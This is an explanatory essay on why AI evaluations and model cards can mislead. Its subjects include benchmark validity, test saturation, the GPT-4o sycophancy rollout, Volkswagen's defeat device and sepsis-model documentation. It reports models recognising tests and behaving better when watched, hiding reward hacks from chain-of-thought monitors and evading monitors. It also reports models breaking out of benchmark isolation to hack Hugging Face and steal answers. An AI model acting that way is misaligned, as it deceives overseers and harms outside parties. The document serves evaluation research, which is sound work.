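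In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test an aircraft system that may fail in only one ten-hour flight in a billion. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they put the expected time to a single failure at about 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They found an exception for systems that seldom receive an input and can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time falls to 16 days.

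A language model is closer to this exception than an autopilot is, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made very extensive tests feasible. Other doubts had therefore become more important, such as whether engineers can trust the test software and the "oracle", which decides whether each answer is correct. The oracle for a language model may be another language model. If it detects only half of the harmful answers, a clean run of n trials supports a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n. If it never recognises some type of harmful answer, more trials provide no evidence about how often that type occurs.

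Repeated testing and repair also have diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause the most frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them reduces the risk by less.

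Newer methods get more information out of each test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a given harmful behaviour, instead of recording only whether it did so in a single trial. The largest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, so a developer can extrapolate from a small test to a large release. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. A developer with 10,000 test queries could therefore forecast behaviour over ten million, which is still far short of a billion. The developer would also have to assume that users will ask the same sorts of things as the testers did.

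### Construct validity

These calculations cover only failures on the test's own tasks. They don't establish construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. Psychologists developed this idea for traits that can't be checked directly, such as personality. A "harmlessness" test for a language model might mainly measure whether the model refuses requests that contain alarming words. Such a test could give a high score to a model that helps with dangerous requests when they are worded politely.

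In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers deal with this problem in benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, dated 2018 to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and a language model screened these down to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a set of questions about each.

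| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) concerned contested ideas, and the reviewers give harmlessness as an example. Many benchmarks also relied on readily available data, which supplied all the tasks in 12.3% of them and some of the tasks in another 27.0%. Reusing such data can distort a score in ways that are hard to notice. For example, if a benchmark borrows questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators, the questions will use numbers that suit arithmetic by hand, and the score will not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

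Even a good benchmark can become less valid over time. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid for what it tests. But models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because their training data included the original questions or close copies. Researchers call this contamination. It can raise a score without any gain in ability, and it can happen by accident.

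The review shows how often authors leave the validity of their benchmarks unexamined. We can't infer from this how often the benchmarks mislead people, because a benchmark may still work even if its authors never justified it. The review also leaves out tests that AI companies build for their own use without peer review, such as Anthropic's research tasks. Most papers had one main reviewer, and when the team reviewed 46 papers twice, agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

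### BenchRisk: scoring the benchmarks

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined 26 popular benchmarks and listed the ways they can fail, as reliability engineers do for aircraft. They found 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a decision, and 196 measures that reduce the risk. Their scoring method, BenchRisk, gives each failure a severity between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1. Each measure cuts the severity, the likelihood or both by a set proportion, and the benchmark earns points equal to the resulting fall in severity × likelihood.

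One failure is that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, and so tune their models to it. This failure has a severity of 0.8. The makers of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, restrict testing on demand, which cuts the likelihood from 1 to 0.3 and the risk from 0.8 to 0.24. AILuminate earns 0.56 points for that reduction. WinoGrande, a test of common sense that anyone can run without limit, earns none.

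BenchRisk groups the points into five scores from 0 to 100, for comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity. All 26 benchmarks had significant risk on at least one of the five. Longevity was the weakest, and 24 of the 26 scored 28 or less. The other two, AILuminate with 75 and a private version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI with 52, keep material secret, which makes them harder for outsiders to check. Most of the benchmark authors were academics, who have good reasons to publish their questions so that others can repeat the work. No benchmark scored above 59 for comprehensiveness, and the makers of 16 had done nothing about a task too broad for their questions to cover.

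Like a risk matrix, BenchRisk multiplies likelihood by severity, and its severities and reductions are also expert judgements. When five of the co-authors scored one benchmark separately, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 measures. AILuminate, which scored highest overall, shares at least one author with BenchRisk. The team also plans to accept benchmark makers' statements about their own practices without asking for evidence. The scores are most useful as a guide to specific weaknesses to look for, and a high score shows only that a benchmark's makers have dealt with failures that BenchRisk already lists.

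### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A valid capability test can still be misleading when a model does badly on it. A model that completes a task has the ability to do it, but when a model fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may not have found the right way to draw it out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound.

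In one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. The first testers had reported their result honestly, but readers had no way to tell how much of the model's ability the test had missed.

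A low score after months of skilled work is better evidence that a model lacks an ability than one after an afternoon, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have found the best a model can do. To assess the risk of misuse, testers only need to get better results from the model than attackers would. They may have advantages, such as access to a version without safety training, but they lose these if someone steals the model. Barnett and Thiergart think current tests fall short of this standard. A model acting on its own could be harder still to assess, because it might use abilities that no tester had found, or recognise the test and hold back.

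### When a test saturates

A test is saturated when models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. Suppose any model able to replace a researcher would score above the threshold on a research test. As long as harmless models score below it, a low score is strong evidence that a model is harmless. But once 98% of harmless models also score above the threshold, a high score has a likelihood ratio of 0.98, which makes it almost no evidence either way. A low score would still be informative, but hardly any model now gets one.

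This happened with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic says in the system card that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of research ability, which "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out the researcher threshold. On the code task, the model reached a 427-fold speed-up, over the 300-fold line, using an experimental scaffold. That more than doubled its result with the standard scaffold, so the standard test had also underestimated the model's ability. The model had saturated the company's cybersecurity tests as well.

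Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff instead. It asked them whether better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the last five, and reported that each had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. The final result in the card is 0 out of 16. Anthropic called its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model", and as a precaution prepared a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

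Anthropic relied on the same survey in a later risk report. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, lists several faults in the survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so people who put the chance at 1% had to tick the same box as people who put it at 49%. The form also asked about abilities "we don't expect to see", which may have steered the answers. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and one of those five never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold.

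METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but it relied on different evidence: its own test results, and months of public use without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but did not. Anthropic also noticed and disclosed the saturation, so that failure was visible. The survey was more likely to mislead readers, because "0 out of 16" looks as definite as a test score and the wording of the questions did not appear beside it.

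Anthropic's later system cards show the same difficulty. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, bases its overall conclusion on the finding that the new model did not surpass the company's most capable one, so any mistake about the earlier model would carry over. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell below its policy's threshold for helping to make novel chemical or biological weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. For Mythos 5.1, it reported that its test of the model's ability to run an influence campaign also seemed to be saturated.

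### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Saturation is at least visible in the scores. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, a model many people used through ChatGPT, after good results on tests that still worked. The update had a serious fault that none of those tests measured. It was sycophantic, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

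OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual checks. The results of the automated tests, especially those of behaviour, were generally good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but had not explicitly asked the testers to look for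 it and had no release test that measured it. Managers weighed the testers' unease against the good results and decided to launch.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. The model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

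The A/B test had poor construct validity for sycophancy. It measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A sycophantic model was probably at least as likely to do well as an honest one, so the good result had a likelihood ratio of about 1 or less in favor of honesty. Similar ratings had also helped train the model, so the test partly checked whether the training had worked. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

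OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process, but other faults that its tests don't measure could get through in the same way. The company also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. This may do more to catch unmeasured faults than the sycophancy tests. OpenAI also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

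### What imperfect tests still catch

Testing can easily find common failures, even though rare ones are hard to rule out. A fault that affects one request in a hundred has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 representative trials. This is good enough for many uses. If a company can tolerate one bad answer in a thousand, 3,000 such trials without a failure support, at the usual 95% confidence level, the claim that the system meets that standard. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that people had read a fixed numerical limit into their earlier paper, when they had meant that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing someone can pay for.

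Tests that look for faults do not need to be representative, because one confirmed case of a model helping with a weapon shows that it can happen, however odd the request. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the model sometimes took risky actions without asking permission, had become better at carrying out suspicious side tasks unnoticed by automated monitors, and repeatedly broke the rules of two coding tasks. The company judged that none of its findings should affect the release, but users and later testers knew what to watch for. Barnett and Thiergart, who are among the stricter critics of these tests, accept that a demonstrated ability is firm evidence and can show when a developer must act.

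When a test finds a fault, the developer will usually want to retrain the model to remove it. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair can introduce new faults, and they saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except a long run without failures. If the old version had passed 10,000 other trials, the developer cannot simply count those trials as evidence for the new one.

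## Evaluation suites: when the model recognises or affects the test

Test results apply to ordinary use only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Diesel cars are the best-known case in which this assumption failed.

### Volkswagen's diesel engines

Before a manufacturer can sell a car in the United States, it has to show that the exhaust meets federal limits. In the official test, the car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds and instruments measure the exhaust. For Volkswagen's diesels, the limit on nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, was 0.07 grams per mile.

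In a 2014 study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and measured their emissions on the road instead. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW was generally at or below it. Both Volkswagens met the limit when tested on rollers in a California state laboratory.

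Volkswagen blamed technical faults for its cars' high emissions and updated the software in a recall, but regulators still found that emissions were too high. In September 2015, with approval of its 2016 models at stake, the company admitted that the cars had a "defeat device", software that recognised the official test from signals such as speed, air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly turns when a car is on rollers. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars were affected worldwide.

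The certificates looked normal because the laboratory readings were correct. The cars did emit that little on the rollers, and a second laboratory would have got the same figures. A clean diesel and one with a defeat device would both pass, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and gave almost no evidence of how much the car emitted in traffic. An auditor could not have found Volkswagen's fraud from the test records, because the deception was in the car.

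### Conditional behaviour that nobody designed

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the defeat device deliberately, but a language model could acquire something similar in training without anyone intending it. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) explains how this could happen. It analyses the incentives of an AI agent that earns reward for completing a task and loses some reward whenever an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule.

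Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gains 10 points for completing a task and loses 20 for a detected violation. If it follows the rules, it completes 40% of its tasks and averages 4 points. If it breaks a rule, it completes 90%, and the monitor detects one violation in five, so it averages 9 − 4 = 5 points. Training strengthens whatever earns more reward, which here is breaking the rule. Following the rules would earn more only if the monitor detected more than one violation in four.

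Developers also train models specifically to follow safety rules. The monitor might detect every violation during that training, so breaking a rule would average 9 − 20 = −11 points. An agent that can distinguish this training from its ordinary tasks scores highest by breaking rules only in its ordinary tasks. If a safety test resembles the safety training, the agent will pass it, much as the Volkswagens did on the rollers. Baum adds that further training can make the agent better at evading the monitor. He shows that common incentives favour such an agent, but not that any particular model works this way.

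Investigators could look for Volkswagen's defeat device in the engine software and the engineers' emails. A model that behaves differently in a test has no equivalent line of code to find, and its developers may not have known that it would. The difference may also have an innocent cause, such as the model treating an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a piece of fiction.

### How often models recognise tests

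Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often a model mentions a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Another model usually does the reading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told its testers directly that it thought they were testing it. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes its reply to safety researchers: "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

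Anthropic also looks for awareness that a model does not write down. An investigator reviews each transcript from an automated audit, using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the awareness to a definite choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the results for several Claude models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has figures based on written reasoning, including some from Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception.

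| Setting and measure | Model | Share showing awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's deception tests, written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, same reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| Simulated coding work at OpenAI, written reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Anthropic's automated audits, internal activity | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
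| | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The newer model shows more awareness of being tested in every setting, but the settings are not comparable. GPT-6 Astra mentioned a test about four times as often in Apollo's staged scenarios as in the simulated coding work that OpenAI built from real tasks.

According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that the two models did about equally well on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading over time. This follows if evaluation awareness raises scores, since the same score would then be weaker evidence that the newer model is aligned.

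Counts of how often a model recognises a test can also be too low if they rely on its written reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and could do many more tasks without one. In one test, just telling the model that a monitor would read its reasoning made it write disproportionately little.

### What recognition does to behaviour

A high rate of test awareness makes good behaviour in the test harder to interpret, but it is not evidence that the model behaves worse outside the test, because a model that recognises a test may still behave as it would anywhere else. Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or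 worse, or by how much.

Telling a model that it is in a test can show whether this knowledge changes its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment using a task with a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the instructions included an extra line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%.

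This is direct evidence that awareness can change behaviour, but peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and used a line picked because it seemed the most telling in earlier experiments. A model might also read the line as a hint about what the user wants. The 34% comes from an artificial task too, so nobody knows how close it is to the rate in ordinary use.

In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, by contrast, voiced suspicion of a test did not explain why GPT-6 Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had both models produce that step with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra mentioned a test more often, so it might have done better only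 because it suspected one. But when OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had voiced any suspicion, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. Suspicion that the models did not voice could still explain the difference.

Awareness of being tested can also make a bad result less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to be on by accident. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. In its reasoning, the model often considered that everything might be simulated. If it attacks only when it is right that the targets are simulated, the test exaggerates the danger. But AISI noted that in earlier incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a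 real environment as simulated before exceeding their limits. A model that makes this mistake could do real harm while believing it is in a test.

### Google's accidental penalty on reasoning

Developers read the chain of thought both to catch misbehaviour and to measure awareness, and both become less reliable if it stops reflecting what the model does. This can happen by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or "reward hack", is a way to earn reward without doing the task properly, such as writing code that works only on the cases the grader will check.

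Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, the model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61%. On its own, this drop would look like an improvement, because it would also have happened if the model had given up shortcuts. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

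If those signs are a fair measure of the shortcuts, the model took 126 by the end of training for every 100 at the start. The number it took silently rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it discussed fell only from about 89 to 80. The 61% is much larger than that fall because it counts words, and the model presumably used fewer words even for the shortcuts it did mention.

The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

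That policy is easy to break by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic did not notice it for a long time. This gives readers a reason to trust those models' reasoning less, though it doesn't prove that the reasoning became misleading.

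Even a developer that follows the policy perfectly may have the same problem. *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* describes small experiments in which penalties on a model's final output also changed its reasoning. Early in training, the model wrote that it had seen the correct answer in the code that would check its work. Later it stopped mentioning the code and appeared to solve the problem from scratch.

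### When a model gets outside the test

Testers also assume that a model will stay inside the test environment and won't gain access to the answers. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the measurement depended heavily on how METR treated those runs.

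A much more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. To measure the models' full capability, the company had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity and relied on isolation instead. OpenAI (2026) described the environment as highly isolated, with network access only for installing software packages through an internal server.

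The isolation failed, and the models found a way onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the benchmark's solutions, so they broke into its systems and took test solutions from its database. Both companies detected the activity, and Hugging Face stopped it on its own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services. OpenAI says the models got into individual accounts on those services but did not compromise the services as a whole.

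OpenAI concluded that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark. It said the main lesson was that "model security and safety must keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities", and promised stronger containment, monitoring and access controls. In August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks.

If nobody had noticed the break-in, the benchmark could have counted stolen solutions as solved problems, and the score would have looked normal. The isolation around a hacking test also has to withstand the best hacking the model can do, but testers don't know how good that is until they have run the test that measures it.

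OpenAI later built a test of the same temptation from the hardest ExploitGym problems, planting a second copy of the answer in a part of the test system that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the set-up was contrived and easy to recognise, and that GPT-6 Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of the runs. This is a fair reason to give GPT-6 Astra's result less weight, and OpenAI itself suggests treating such tests much like ones the model has already seen in training. But recognising a trap doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid it, since GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning also discussed how the trap was built and it still attacked in most runs.

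### Remedies and their limits

A more realistic test is harder for a model to recognise as a test. The method behind OpenAI's simulated coding work makes its tests more realistic by starting from real conversations, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares its forecasts with what happened after release. Among 13 categories of behaviour whose rates changed by a factor of more than 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change for 12. Tests made of deliberately challenging prompts got 7 right, about what chance would give. However, according to Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks ahead of GPT-5.6 launch*, the simulation was wrong by a factor of ten or more for one behaviour, a reward hack in GPT-5.4 called "Calculator Hacking".

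The imitation is good but imperfect. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Old conversations can't include uses that people haven't thought of yet. The tests also can't rule out rare events. Neither model received a flag at the highest severity in 54,218 tasks, but by the 3/n rule that only supports an upper limit of about one in 18,000 on the rate. This limit assumes that the monitor missed nothing, although it relied largely on the chain of thought.

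Evidence from ordinary use doesn't depend on a test imitating that use. The European Union has required emissions from new types of car to be measured on the road since September 2017, and the nearest equivalent for AI is to monitor what a model does for real users. OpenAI now monitors GPT-6 Astra whenever it uses tools, inside or outside the company, and has published a record of incidents involving its agents. But this evidence arrives only once people are exposed to the model, and a monitor is less reliable than an exhaust sensor. OpenAI says that most highly destructive actions would be obvious from the actions alone, but deliberately poor work on safety research can look like an honest mistake unless the model's reasoning shows the intent. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

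Examining a model's internals may reveal that it recognises a test even when it never writes this down. Researchers can test their tools on models with planted faults, but internal activity that accompanies a choice did not necessarily cause it. To test for a cause, they can change the activity and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, suppressing patterns associated with recognising a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Awareness of being tested had probably made the model's results look better. The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the same patterns may help a model notice suspicious requests in real use. Suppressing them could therefore cause misbehaviour that the unaltered model would not show in ordinary use.

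## Model cards and system cards: documentation that outlives the system it describes

Developers publish many of their test results in a model card or system card, which customers and regulators may consult for as long as the product is on sale. If the model or its use changes, the card stays the same until somebody revises it.

### The original proposal

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that every released model should come with a record of one or two pages. They presented the idea at a conference in January 2019, when people who wanted to use a trained model usually had no way to find out where it performed badly. Their card has nine sections:

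- model details, including the version and date
- intended use, including uses the developer advises against
- factors that may affect performance, such as lighting or a person's age
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- results, broken down by those factors
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

The intended readers range from engineers choosing between models to policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions.

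One of the two sample cards describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. The card recommends the model for uses such as finding smiling photos, advises against using it to judge emotions, and gives error rates by age and gender. The model's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. A card suits this model because the model does one thing, its developers can list the likely uses, and the tests measure the task users will give it.

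The second sample card covers two versions of a model that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed badly on comments containing words like "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 performed much more evenly across terms. Mitchell and her co-authors concluded that a card needs updating with each new release. They also warned that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of the people who write it, and doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones.

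### From models to systems

Companies then began to build products out of models, filters, instructions and other software. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises where data, model and product meet and not in the model alone. A system card can therefore cover safeguards that a model card leaves out, but it still describes one arrangement at one date. Four common changes can make it out of date:

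| Change | What may no longer apply |
|---|---|
| The developer updates the model | Test scores and known limitations |
| A customer connects it to email or a database | The list of possible harms, since a wrong answer can become a wrong action |
| Someone runs it as an agent | Scores from single answers, since errors can build up over many steps |
| The developer uses it internally | Descriptions of users and safeguards, which may differ from those for the public product |

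Agents are especially hard to document because several companies may each control a part. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes Breeze, a product that lets customers of the business software company HubSpot build agents from templates. The customer decides what triggers an agent and whether its actions need approval. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and the customer can't inspect the underlying OpenAI model, so neither could write a complete card alone.

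Internal use poses a further problem because developers usually publish a card when they release a model, and a model can do harm before then. For example, an unreleased research prototype took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face.

### How complete the cards are

The largest study of model cards is now mainly of historical interest. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, looked at the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Fewer than half had a card, but those 32,111 models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained:

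| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39.0% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47.0% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9.0% |

A section may be present without reflecting much thought. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 matched the template text of two automatic model-building tools. These sections may still be useful if the tools measure emissions correctly, but they show that counting keywords is not enough to distinguish a considered statement from a default one.

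Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding a card affects a model's popularity. One of them wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes each. Over the next three weeks, weekly downloads of these models rose moderately compared with 92 similar models, although the models themselves had not changed. The cards may have helped people find suitable models, but they may also have made the models look more trustworthy.

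*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a newer and much smaller study, examined 100 Hugging Face model cards. Over 90% covered evaluation metrics, but about 80% had nothing on interpretability (how the model reaches its answers). The two studies chose and scored their cards differently, so the higher figure for evaluation doesn't show that documentation practice has improved.

For the largest developers, the best evidence comes from a yearly index that scores companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covered 13 companies. Seven supplied their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six. The average score was about 41 out of 100, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which readers would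 need to know to judge contamination.

The average was 58 in 2024, but part of the fall may be due to the questions, which Stanford HAI notes changed for the first time in 2025. Some companies did become less open about things they had previously disclosed. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used in training, but it stopped doing so in 2025.

Developers document agents less well than the models inside them. Staufer and colleagues searched public sources for 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, and gave the companies four weeks to correct the results. Eight of the facts concerned safety, and 135 of the resulting 240 fields were empty. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents,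 though some companies may have tested their agents and kept the results private. The study also left out agents that companies use only internally.

In China, published safety results for individual models are rarer. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result of their own, and for 22 of those the result came after launch.

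### Missing fields and outdated fields

An outdated field in a model card is harder to notice than a missing one. If a card has no section on limitations, readers can see the gap and ask the developer about it or choose another model. But if a card reports that a model refused 99% of dangerous requests, and the developer has since retrained the model, the figure looks the same as it did when it was accurate. A completeness study would still count the field as filled.

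*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a standard way to present test results and scores how completely developers report them. It acknowledges that the score measures the documentation and not the rigour of the test, and that a developer might still present a high score as proof of a good evaluation. Contamination, one of the main threats to a benchmark's validity, doesn't affect the score.

### The Epic sepsis model

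Hospitals were given precise figures that did not apply to them before frontier AI existed. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, included in its software a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic told customers in its documentation that the model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

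In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Across 38,455 stays at the university's hospital, the model had an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, it raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 12% of those involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%.

There was no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis and 67% of patients with it. The absence of an alert therefore had a likelihood ratio of only 0.83 / 0.67, or about 1.24, in favor of no sepsis. It lowered the chance of sepsis from 6.6% to 5.4%, which gave doctors little reason for reassurance.

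The gap came partly from what Epic had counted as sepsis. Its developers had relied on billing codes and on signs that doctors had begun treatment, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. A model trained on doctors' actions can do well by recognising that a doctor already suspects sepsis, which doesn't help that doctor. Timing also mattered, since the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range, when the Michigan researchers included risk scores from up to three hours after sepsis began. Epic had also developed the model on records from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, so other hospitals' patients and routines could differ.

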